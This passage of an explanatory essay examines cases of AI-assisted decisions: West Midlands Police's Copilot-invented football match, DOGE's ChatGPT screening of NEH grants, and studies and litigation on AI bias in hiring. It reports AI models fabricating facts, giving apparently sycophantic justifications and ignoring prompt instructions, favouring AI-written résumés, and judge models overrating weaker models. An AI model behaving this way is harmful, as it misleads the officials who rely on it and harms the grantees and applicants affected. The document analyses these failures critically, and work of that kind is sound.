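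The match went ahead without Maccabi's fans. The Jerusalem Post's *Ex UK police chief investigated for gross misconduct after Maccabi Tel Aviv* reports 11 arrests and no major disruption. This does not settle whether the ban was necessary, because nobody can know what would have happened if the fans had attended under close police control.

### "We do not use AI"

On 1 December 2025, MPs asked Guildford whether the West Ham match had come from an AI search. He said no and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026, he told them that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. "We do not use AI," he said, adding that an officer had found the match through Google. When the committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

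He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. He wrote that the match had come from Copilot and that he had learned this while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection. He apologised and said that his earlier answers reflected what he honestly believed at the time.

The committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Staff had not initially told him or O'Hara about Copilot. But by 6 January others in the force knew, and he had had five weeks since the first hearing to find out. The committee called his failure to do so "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". In both the report and his two wrong answers about it, a senior officer repeated what a subordinate had supplied without asking for the evidence.

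Investigators could still trace the invented match to Copilot because somebody in the force admitted it, and the committee saw evidence linking other claims to a Copilot query. The worst gap in the decision record concerns the meeting with the Dutch police, which did more than anything else to change the force's position. The only notes made during the meeting no longer exist. Cooke also found that officers had written up several other key records a considerable time after the events. Keeping every prompt would have shown what Copilot contributed, but it would not have resolved the dispute about what the Dutch police said.

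### Investigations and new rules

Guildford retired on 16 January, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. He said the "political and media frenzy" around his position was now harming the force (Jacques, 2026, *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations over decision to ban*). Three days later, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which handles the most serious complaints against police in England and Wales, used its own powers to open an investigation.

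On 29 April the Home Affairs Committee published the government's response to its report. The government was already reviewing its guidance to advisory groups to help them challenge evidence more effectively. It declined for now to create a formal way to escalate sensitive cases. The committee had also asked it to keep elected politicians off these groups. The government agreed that members should have relevant expertise, but left the choice to local authorities.

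On 26 August, the IOPC (2026) announced that it had notified five people that they were under investigation. Guildford, one senior officer and one member of staff are being investigated for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The IOPC is examining whether Guildford failed to ensure that the report of 24 October was properly scrutinised. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A notice does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow, and the investigation was still open in September.

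The IOPC also said in its statement that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. But in Cooke's timeline, the group advised the ban eight days before it received the report, so the report can only have supported the decision to keep the ban in place.

The inspectorate published its final report in September, under a new chief inspector. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends that chief constables apply strong quality checks to any intelligence or risk assessment produced with AI's help. It also recommends new guidance telling members of advisory groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify whatever it produces. Some laws on police reports already require similar declarations. West Midlands Police has said that it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence work.

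A duty to declare AI use would have helped the advisory group only if the person who used Copilot had admitted it, and that person was already using it without authorisation. Verification would have caught the West Ham match. But if officers had verified only the material they knew came from AI, they would have missed the error about the 5,000 officers, and probably those about the flags and the taxi drivers. Checking every factual claim in the report against the Dutch documents would have caught most of the errors, whether a person or AI had produced them.

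## The humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In March 2025 a US government employee asked ChatGPT the same question about each of 1,162 humanities grants and used the answers to help choose which ones to cancel. The West Midlands Police case involved a single unchecked answer, in which Copilot invented a football match.

Early that April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Several associations of scholars and writers sued, along with seven people who had lost grants. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that the people who carried them out had no legal authority to do so. Her opinion quotes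 the prompt and dozens of ChatGPT's answers, which show how the wording of one question affected many decisions.

### The agency and the orders

Congress created the NEH in 1965 to support research, teaching and public programmes in the humanities. An application normally goes through a panel of expert reviewers, the agency's staff and a council of 26 private citizens before the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The agency rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, an official with about two decades at the NEH, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the recipients had not complied with the terms.

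On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants and programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. DEI is a loose name for efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion or discrimination. In a second order that day, he told agencies to stop funding "gender ideology". In February he told them to review all their grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office he had set up to cut spending. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for one side of the case, points out that the January orders did not define DEI.

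Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the review for DOGE. Neither had worked in government or judged the merit of humanities projects before. Both had a low opinion of the grants before Fox asked ChatGPT about any of them. By the time they met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from President Biden's term. About $322 million from those grants was still unspent, and Cavanaugh wrote that the government could presumably claw it back.

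### The question Fox asked

NEH staff had begun their own review. They rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium or low for its links to DEI and the other subjects in the orders, and marked it "N/A" if they saw no link. Fox counted the grants that staff had flagged as DEI, including some with only a medium or low rating. He then went back through the grants marked N/A for more that DOGE could cancel.

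For each of these, he gave ChatGPT the short description in the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond "factually" in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

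The words "at all" made the test very broad. Trump had told agencies to identify grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" DEI, and NEH staff had looked for grants that promoted it. Fox asked only whether there was some relation to DEI. A history of racial segregation would meet that test even if its author supported no DEI policies.

The required answer format made the problem worse. NEH staff had four ratings, while ChatGPT had only two and could not answer "slightly" or "unclear". The limit of 120 characters, or about twenty words, left little room to explain how weak a link was. ChatGPT also had to give its verdict before its explanation. A language model writes its reply in order, so unless it works through the question beforehand, it gives an answer such as "Yes" first and then writes a justification for it.

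One grant McMahon discusses was for recovering damaged ancient writings, traditionally attributed to Moses but not in the Hebrew Bible. The work was highly technical and involved photographing the manuscripts at many wavelengths of light to make lost text readable. The description mentioned that the texts offered insight into Jewish thought of two thousand years ago, and ChatGPT answered yes on that basis. The answer is defensible given what Fox had asked, since a project about a religious and ethnic minority has some relation to diversity. A person who was asked whether the project promoted DEI would probably have said no, as NEH staff apparently had.

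ChatGPT also answered yes for *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how plastics companies got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. Its reason was that the industry had "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and it added the tag "#DEI". The words "at all" in the question don't explain this answer, which summarizes the project fairly but gives no link to DEI. The answer also broke two of Fox's instructions by running to almost 180 characters and using the phrase "this description". Anyone reading through the answers had good reason to check this one.

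### A broad question put to grants that staff had cleared

Fox asked ChatGPT about the grants least likely to promote DEI, because staff had already picked out the likely ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff had missed 50 grants that promoted DEI among every 1,000 they cleared. Suppose also that ChatGPT correctly flags all 50, but wrongly flags 40% of the other 950, or 380 grants. Only 12% of the 430 flagged grants would promote DEI, even though ChatGPT had missed none that did.

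A broad question can still be a sensible way to start a search, because someone can then read the grants it picks out and remove the false alarms, whereas nobody will look again at a grant that a narrow question missed. Fox testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". That would be a good defence if he had then reviewed them, but McMahon found no evidence that he or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked whether the explanations made sense. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

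A hurried human reviewer might also have flagged the plastics history. But several reviewers would have read "DEI" in different ways, and their disagreements would have shown that the term needed a definition. Fox's prompt applied the same low bar to every grant, so no such disagreements arose. The only disagreement was between ChatGPT and the NEH staff who had marked these grants N/A, and Fox sided with ChatGPT without opening an application.

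### An acting chairman who did not know

Fox merged ChatGPT's yes answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet of 1,057 grants. He entered "Yes" for every grant in the column "Yes / No DEI?", so a grant that staff had rated low looked the same as one they had rated high. A second column, "DEI Rationale", contained either a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word.

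Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written those explanations. He testified that he had not known and that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

He objected to the list anyway. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the projects marked N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He said there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the stated rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component. He evidently saw that some explanations were poor, though he did not know that they came from an AI. But in the same email he acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

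They had also been pressuring McDonald. The day before, Fox had written that they were "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer McDonald to stay on their side, but that he should say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

Fox sent the cancellation notices himself, from an email address outside the NEH's official channels. They ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald". McDonald testified that he had not typed this, although he had allowed DOGE to use his name. The version McMahon quotes said that the recipients' grants no longer met the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was moving its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The historian of plastics could not have learned from it that an AI had linked the project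 to DEI, and so could not have pointed out the mistake.

Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the chair. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon called his name on the notices a "fig leaf" and concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions. If they had told McDonald about ChatGPT, he would have had another objection and perhaps a reason to withhold his name. He probably could not have stopped the cancellations, because Fox and Cavanaugh had already overruled him on grounds unrelated to AI. He was worse placed than the chief constable in Birmingham, who also did not know about the AI but had the authority to correct his force's report.

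### The judge's explanation for the answers

McMahon suggests why so many of the explanations were poor. She writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and so supplied them. She connects this with such tools' tendency to hallucinate, but she is describing sycophancy. Most of the explanations she quotes describe the project accurately and then draw a conclusion that does not follow.

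This is an inference from the quality of the answers, and the opinion reports no test of it. The prompt gives it some support, since someone who asks whether a thing relates "at all" to a subject may sound as if they hope it does. But Fox asked a question without stating a view, and in the experiments by Dubois and colleagues, questions produced almost no sycophancy. ChatGPT could have picked up a pattern from Fox's earlier requests only if it had access to them, for instance if he sent many in one conversation, and the opinion does not say how he sent them.

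ChatGPT also said no to some grants. Two projects involved veterans, one through discussions of Chinese Americans' experiences of war and the other through war literature for veterans and others in West Texas. ChatGPT answered yes to the Chinese American project and no to the Texan one, explaining that the Texan project "focuses on veterans". If it had simply been producing reasons to say yes, it could easily have found one for both. The two answers suggest that it counted a focus on a minority as a relation to DEI, which Fox's wording allowed. That would also explain its answer about the Moses manuscripts, but not the one about the plastics history, so there may be no single explanation for all the answers.

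Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same model the same descriptions again, with the user saying in one run that he hoped to save as many grants as possible and in another that he hoped to cancel them. If the share of yes answers changed with the user's stated aim, sycophancy would be a likely cause. If it changed only when the prompt defined DEI or left out "at all", the wording would be the main problem.

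Fox's use of the answers was part validation and part automation bias. He already thought badly of the Biden-era grants as a group, and he testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was asking for supporting reasons. But he had probably formed no opinion on most of the individual projects, and for those he followed ChatGPT's answers.

### Whether the classification was ChatGPT's doing

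The First Amendment generally forbids the government from cancelling a grant because it dislikes the views expressed in the funded work. The government's lawyers argued that if anything had sorted these grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. They said Fox had used it only to bring out the relevant context from the descriptions.

McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She wrote that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and had then adopted the answers wholesale. She added that lawyers who had filed court papers with citations invented by AI could have offered the same excuse, but most had accepted their punishment.

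McMahon's answer on viewpoint is hard to dispute. Fox chose to ask about DEI before ChatGPT had classified anything. ChatGPT's errors affected which grants were labelled DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh had decided how the label would be used. She therefore held that it did not matter whether a particular label was correct.

The government's argument was stronger on equal protection, because Fox's prompt did not mention race, religion or sex, and ChatGPT introduced them. According to McMahon, ChatGPT's explanations showed that in hundreds of cases it had answered yes solely because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. For example, it classified a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, an attack on Black Americans, as DEI because the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

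But Fox had searched for racial terms himself before he used ChatGPT. He copied its explanations into his lists unchanged, and testified that he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT from discriminating by race. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him about the Colfax film, he agreed that it was DEI, because "it's focused on a singular race". McMahon ruled that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in an official action, they become the government's own.

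Her wording is broad enough to cover an official who asks a lawful question and receives answers based on an unlawful criterion that nobody can see. She did not have to decide such a case, because the criterion appeared in ChatGPT's explanations, which Fox had pasted into the spreadsheet.

### The record of how DOGE chose the grants

When people challenge a US agency's decision in court, the agency must normally produce the material its decision-makers considered. The government at first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. In December 2025 McMahon found that they contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected", who had selected them or what information those people had reviewed. None of the documents mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT.

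She ordered the government to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. Her finding therefore applies to what the government first presented as the full record, not to everything it had kept. *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, a page by the American Historical Association, which also sued, lists the spreadsheet with Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers among the exhibits. The NEH case is better documented in that respect than the other two, because Krafton's chief executive deleted key conversations with ChatGPT and the Copilot prompts from West Midlands Police are not public.

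The government still could not produce a considered human reason for cancelling each grant, because nobody seems to have had one for most of them. A legal duty to log the use of AI would have revealed the spreadsheet sooner, but the log would have recorded only ChatGPT's answers, not why Fox accepted them.

Some messages are missing too. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon criticised how officials had preserved their records but imposed no penalty. The plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep them out of the lawsuit.

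### How much ChatGPT changed

Most of the grants that ChatGPT labelled as DEI would probably have ended anyway. After Fox compiled the list of 1,057, he and Cavanaugh turned to the roughly 400 Biden-era grants that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI. They presumed these were wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities, and they cancelled nearly all of them. The grants they kept were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

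| | Cancelled | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled DEI by NEH staff or ChatGPT | 1,057 | none |
| Not labelled DEI | about 420 | about 40 |

The second row is the 1,477 grants that DOGE cancelled minus the 1,057 labelled ones. The "none" is based on Cavanaugh's testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep.

On these figures, about 9% of the grants without a label survived. If the 1,057 labelled grants would have survived at the same rate without their labels, about 90 projects lost their funding because of the labels. NEH staff supplied some of the labels, so on this assumption ChatGPT's answers account for a smaller number.

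It could be much higher if Fox and Cavanaugh would otherwise have stopped at the grants that staff had flagged. Wolfson testified that he at first thought the review was about DEI, and that the two men later made clear that it covered anything that did not fit the administration's priorities. ChatGPT's answers may have helped the review expand, since they were Fox's first justification for going beyond the staff's list. But Cavanaugh had sent his list of Biden-era grants on the day of the first meeting, and McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". That makes it more likely that DOGE would have cancelled most of the grants even without ChatGPT.

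ChatGPT probably made more difference to how quickly DOGE worked and how it could present the result. The cancellations were finished 22 days after the first meeting, which was far too little time for two people to read more than a thousand applications. They could have used Fox's keyword search instead, but it would not have given them a sentence of justification for each grant. ChatGPT's explanations made it look as if someone had considered each project and found that it fell under the President's order.

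The explanations hurt the government's case in court. Many named the race, religion or sex of the people a project was about, and McMahon quoted them at length as evidence of discrimination. The government would probably have lost even without them, because she also ruled against it on two grounds that did not depend on ChatGPT. She found that DOGE had no authority to cancel any of the grants, and that it was unlawful to single out grants because of their association with the previous administration.

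### The order and the appeals

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to rescind the notices. She did not order it to pay the grant money, and grant holders may have to sue for that separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the United States.

The American Historical Association's timeline of the case lists one appeal, which the association filed with two other scholarly associations in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed their claims about the NEH's closed programmes and staff cuts. The appeal therefore does not concern the use of ChatGPT. The timeline ends with the ruling of 7 May 2026, so it does not show whether the government has appealed against that ruling.

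## Biased recommendations in hiring

Researchers can estimate how an AI's recommendations affect hiring by showing people similar applicants with and without them, whereas nobody can rerun the NEH cancellations without ChatGPT to see which grants would have survived. Krafton's chief executive knew what he wanted before he opened ChatGPT, but a recruiter with a pile of applications usually has no opinion of any of them until the software ranks them. The main danger in hiring is therefore automation bias rather than validation, although the software may have learned its preferences from recruiters' own past choices.

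*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper's experiment tested whether human reviewers correct biased AI recommendations.

### People who followed a biased recommendation

The researchers, from the University of Washington and Indiana University, recruited 575 Americans online and had usable data from 528. Each participant screened applicants for four jobs, either all well paid, such as construction manager, or all poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. Names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth applicant was unqualified and included to catch inattentive participants.

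Earlier raters had judged the other four applicants about equally qualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

Participants saw no recommendations for the first job. For the other three, they saw balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers wrote these themselves, but set the moderate level by having three real language models rank résumés and measuring how often the models favoured White applicants. They also reversed that bias for some participants, to see whether people would follow it in either direction.

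| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Chose a White majority, well-paid jobs | Chose a White majority, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately biased against them | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
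| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. When the bias was severe, people followed the recommendations slightly less closely, but still did so most of the time. The evidence is weaker for moderate bias, because three of the eight comparisons with balanced recommendations or none were not statistically significant.

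The 90% figure is easy to misread because even participants who chose a White majority also picked one applicant from the other group. For well-paid jobs, the figures imply that each qualified applicant had about a 75% chance of an interview without AI. When the AI recommended only White applicants, that chance rose to about 95% for White applicants and fell to about 55% for those in the other group. The gap could be wider if an employer had fewer interviews to offer.

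The four qualified applicants were equally good, so a sensible person might use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. The experiment therefore shows that people pass on an AI's bias between similar applicants, but not that they would interview a weaker applicant ahead of a clearly stronger one. Participants were also working quickly for $8.65, and the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unqualified applicant. Professional recruiters may be more careful, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference here.

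A low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than they had been without the AI. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 when it ran against them. These participants may have recognised only the kind of bias they had heard about. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

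About half the participants took an implicit association test before they screened anyone. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures together, such as White faces with words for high status, and some employers use it in bias training. The paper's summary says that taking it first can increase the selection of applicants who do not fit a job's stereotype by 13%. For well-paid jobs, the preference for Black applicants rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7%. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the type of job, but no individual comparison was significant, so the 13% is only a trend.

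The significant result is also weak evidence that taking the test protects people from a biased AI. It covered all the trials, including those without recommendations, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices. Participants may simply have guessed from a test about race what the study was about, which the researchers had otherwise tried to hide.

### How a small bias grows

In that experiment, the researchers set the AI's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed how an AI can learn a bias from the people who train it and pass it to others. Participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. The task had a correct answer, and exactly half of the sets were more sad.

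| Who judged the faces | Answered "more sad" |
|---|---|
| 50 people working alone | 53.1% |
| An AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| 50 new people, before using the AI | 49.9% |
| The same new people while using the AI | 56.3% |
| The same new people in their last block with the AI | 61.4% |

The last two figures count the answers people gave before they saw the AI's verdict on that set of faces, so they were not copying it. They had picked up its bias from earlier rounds and were applying it themselves, although they had shown none beforehand.

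Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with a second group of people in place of the AI. That group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and people who then saw those answers chose "more sad" 51.5% of the time, not significantly more than their starting rate of 50.6%. People changed their answer in 33% of the cases where an AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% where another person did. Part of this difference came from labelling the answers as an AI's. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, people still learned the bias, but less of it.

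The AI exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. Suppose that people label faces at random but say "sad" 53% of the time. A system that copies their proportions will match their labels about half the time:

0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 50%

If labels are random except for a 3-point lean towards "sad", a system that always says "sad" will match 53% of them. Training rewards matching the labels, so it pushes the system towards always saying "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training an AI on such labels, and it called every set of faces sad. When they put the same lean into otherwise correct labels, the AI's bias stayed at 3 points, because it could get most answers right from the faces.

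Recruiters often disagree about similar applicants, so past hiring decisions probably resemble the inconsistent labels more than the correct ones. Software trained on those decisions could therefore turn a slight preference into a strong one. This is an inference from an experiment on faces, but the experiment also suggests why a company might miss the problem. The original participants were right 63% of the time, and the AI trained on their answers was right 66%. A company that measured only accuracy would have considered the AI an improvement, even though its bias was five times the participants' bias.

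The researchers did not train another AI on the answers of the newly biased people, so it is unknown how far the bias would grow if the cycle repeated. Their test closest to hiring used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

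Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error was 15.0 points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with a system that was always correct. Here too, people gave their estimates before seeing the system's answer, so their own judgment had improved. They believed the accurate system had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

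### When one model checks another

A company that distrusts its screening software might ask a second model to check the first. How much that helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

In one set of results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set, from 349 models and with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a strong model is likely to fail only where one wrong answer is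 especially plausible or the answer key is wrong.

Suppose one model gives a second opinion on another's answers, and each gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 49 questions and both wrong on 9.

| How the models' errors are related | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 94% |
| When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time | 90% |
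| As above, and both are wrong on 20 questions instead of 9 | 83% |

The 60% comes from the study, but the 20 questions are an assumption. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to interview someone, two wrong answers always match. If both models were again wrong on the same 20 questions, they would be right only 75% of the time when they agreed, barely better than the 70% for one model alone. In the earlier calculation, asking the same assistant again added no information. Asking a different model usually adds some, but less than a company would expect if it assumed the two models were independent.

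Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

They then had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This figure probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. The researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any mistake in the human rating appears in both errors.

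The researchers used these ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the share would have been 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the 20% were wrongly excluded. But when one model underrates a good applicant, the others are more likely to do the same.

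Applying to more firms also helped less when they all used the same model. In a second simulation, in which each firm hired one person, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all shared a model.

### Models that prefer AI-written résumés

Applicants use AI too, so a screening model can also misjudge them by favoring its own writing. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They had nine models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model was then shown its own summary and the human one, without being told which was which, and picked the one it judged stronger.

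After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, the researchers found a bias of 67% to 82% among the larger models, measured as the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time.

AI-written summaries may be better than human ones, and no statistical adjustment captures everything that makes writing good. The researchers therefore asked 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The three models they checked this way tended to choose their own summaries even when people preferred the human one.

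The models seem mainly to prefer AI-written text to human text, with a smaller and less consistent preference for their own, so "self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this effect. Without adjustment for quality, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own work over that of two rivals, but after adjustment the gaps were only 12 and 15.5 points, and none of the differences between models was significant when the researchers used human judgements as the standard. If the models do mainly prefer AI-written text, an applicant would gain most of the advantage by using any good model, not just the one the employer uses.

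To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained a human and an AI version of five applicants' résumés, which competed for four interviews. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest differences in fields such as sales and accounting. A real pool would contain people with different qualifications, which would probably reduce the influence of style.

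Telling the models to ignore who had written a summary reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and that of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote worked better, reducing the bias to 30% and 23%. The vote helped because the small models hardly shared the bias. But a small model may lack the bias because it is a poor judge of writing, and the researchers measured only how much the bias fell, not whether the vote selected better summaries.

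### Evidence that AI can improve selection

People's readiness to follow recommendations can also make hiring fairer. The participants in the Washington experiment showed no significant racial preference without AI, so balanced recommendations had no such preference to correct. Real recruiters have often been less fair. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. If such recruiters followed balanced recommendations as closely as the participants did, their choices would become more equal, although the experiment did not test this.

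Reviewers may also catch some bias. In an earlier hiring experiment that Wilson and colleagues describe, people relied less on an AI's recommendations once they noticed the bias in them. Earlier studies provide inconsistent evidence on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

Better models may help employers even when the models make similar mistakes. In the job-market simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models from different companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. However, the simulation used the researchers' own ratings to define a good applicant and did not compare the models with human recruiters.

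Companies also use screening software to save time. Wilson and colleagues mention one company that reported saving more than £1 million and cutting its hiring time by 90%. Those figures come from a customer story about an AI assessment product and do not show whether the company hired better people. To find that out, an employer would have to randomly assign applicants to screening with or without AI, then compare how well the people hired from each group did their jobs.

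### Mobley v. Workday

When a recruiter follows a biased ranking, the recruiter, the employer and the maker of the software all contribute to the result. In the NEH case, the judge held the government responsible for classifications it had adopted from ChatGPT. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, concerns whether the software company can be responsible too.

Workday's software helps more than 11,500 organisations manage staff and job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for 80 to 100 jobs from 2018 onwards. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the plaintiffs claim that Workday's tools learned from biased data, or copy and worsen employers'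 past discrimination. This alleged process matches the first half of the loop in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, in which an AI learned people's bias and amplified it.

The court refused to dismiss the case at an early stage because the tools plausibly took part in hiring decisions. On 16 May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim for age discrimination. The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday argued that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers, but the court found the applicants "alike in the central way that matters". This was a preliminary ruling with a low standard of proof. Workday also faces claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Workday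 to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. In its filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only one job at a time.

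The Washington experiment weakens the idea that a recruiter's final choice cancels the software's influence, since participants made every choice themselves and still reproduced the bias. But it applies only to applicants whom the software scored or ranked. Workday says there is no evidence of scoring or ranking for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. By its count, the plaintiffs' declarations involve 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

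Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This comparison reveals little about bias, because the claim is open only to people who say they were turned down. A useful comparison would include all applicants and test whether older ones did worse relative to younger ones where the features were on. According to Workday, the data the two sides have exchanged does not include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

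These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she rules for Workday, applicants may each have to prove that the software scored them and that the score kept them from getting an interview, although Workday and the employers would hold the evidence for both in their records.

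## Doctors who are shown an AI's agreement or its error

Medical researchers can use cases whose diagnosis is known, whereas nobody can say for certain which rejected applicant would have done a job best. Many also record a doctor's own answer before showing the AI's. They can then distinguish automation bias, in which wrong advice misleads a doctor into giving up a correct answer, from validation, in which the doctor was already wrong and the AI confirms the error by making the same mistake.

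### Pathologists and an AI that shared their mistakes

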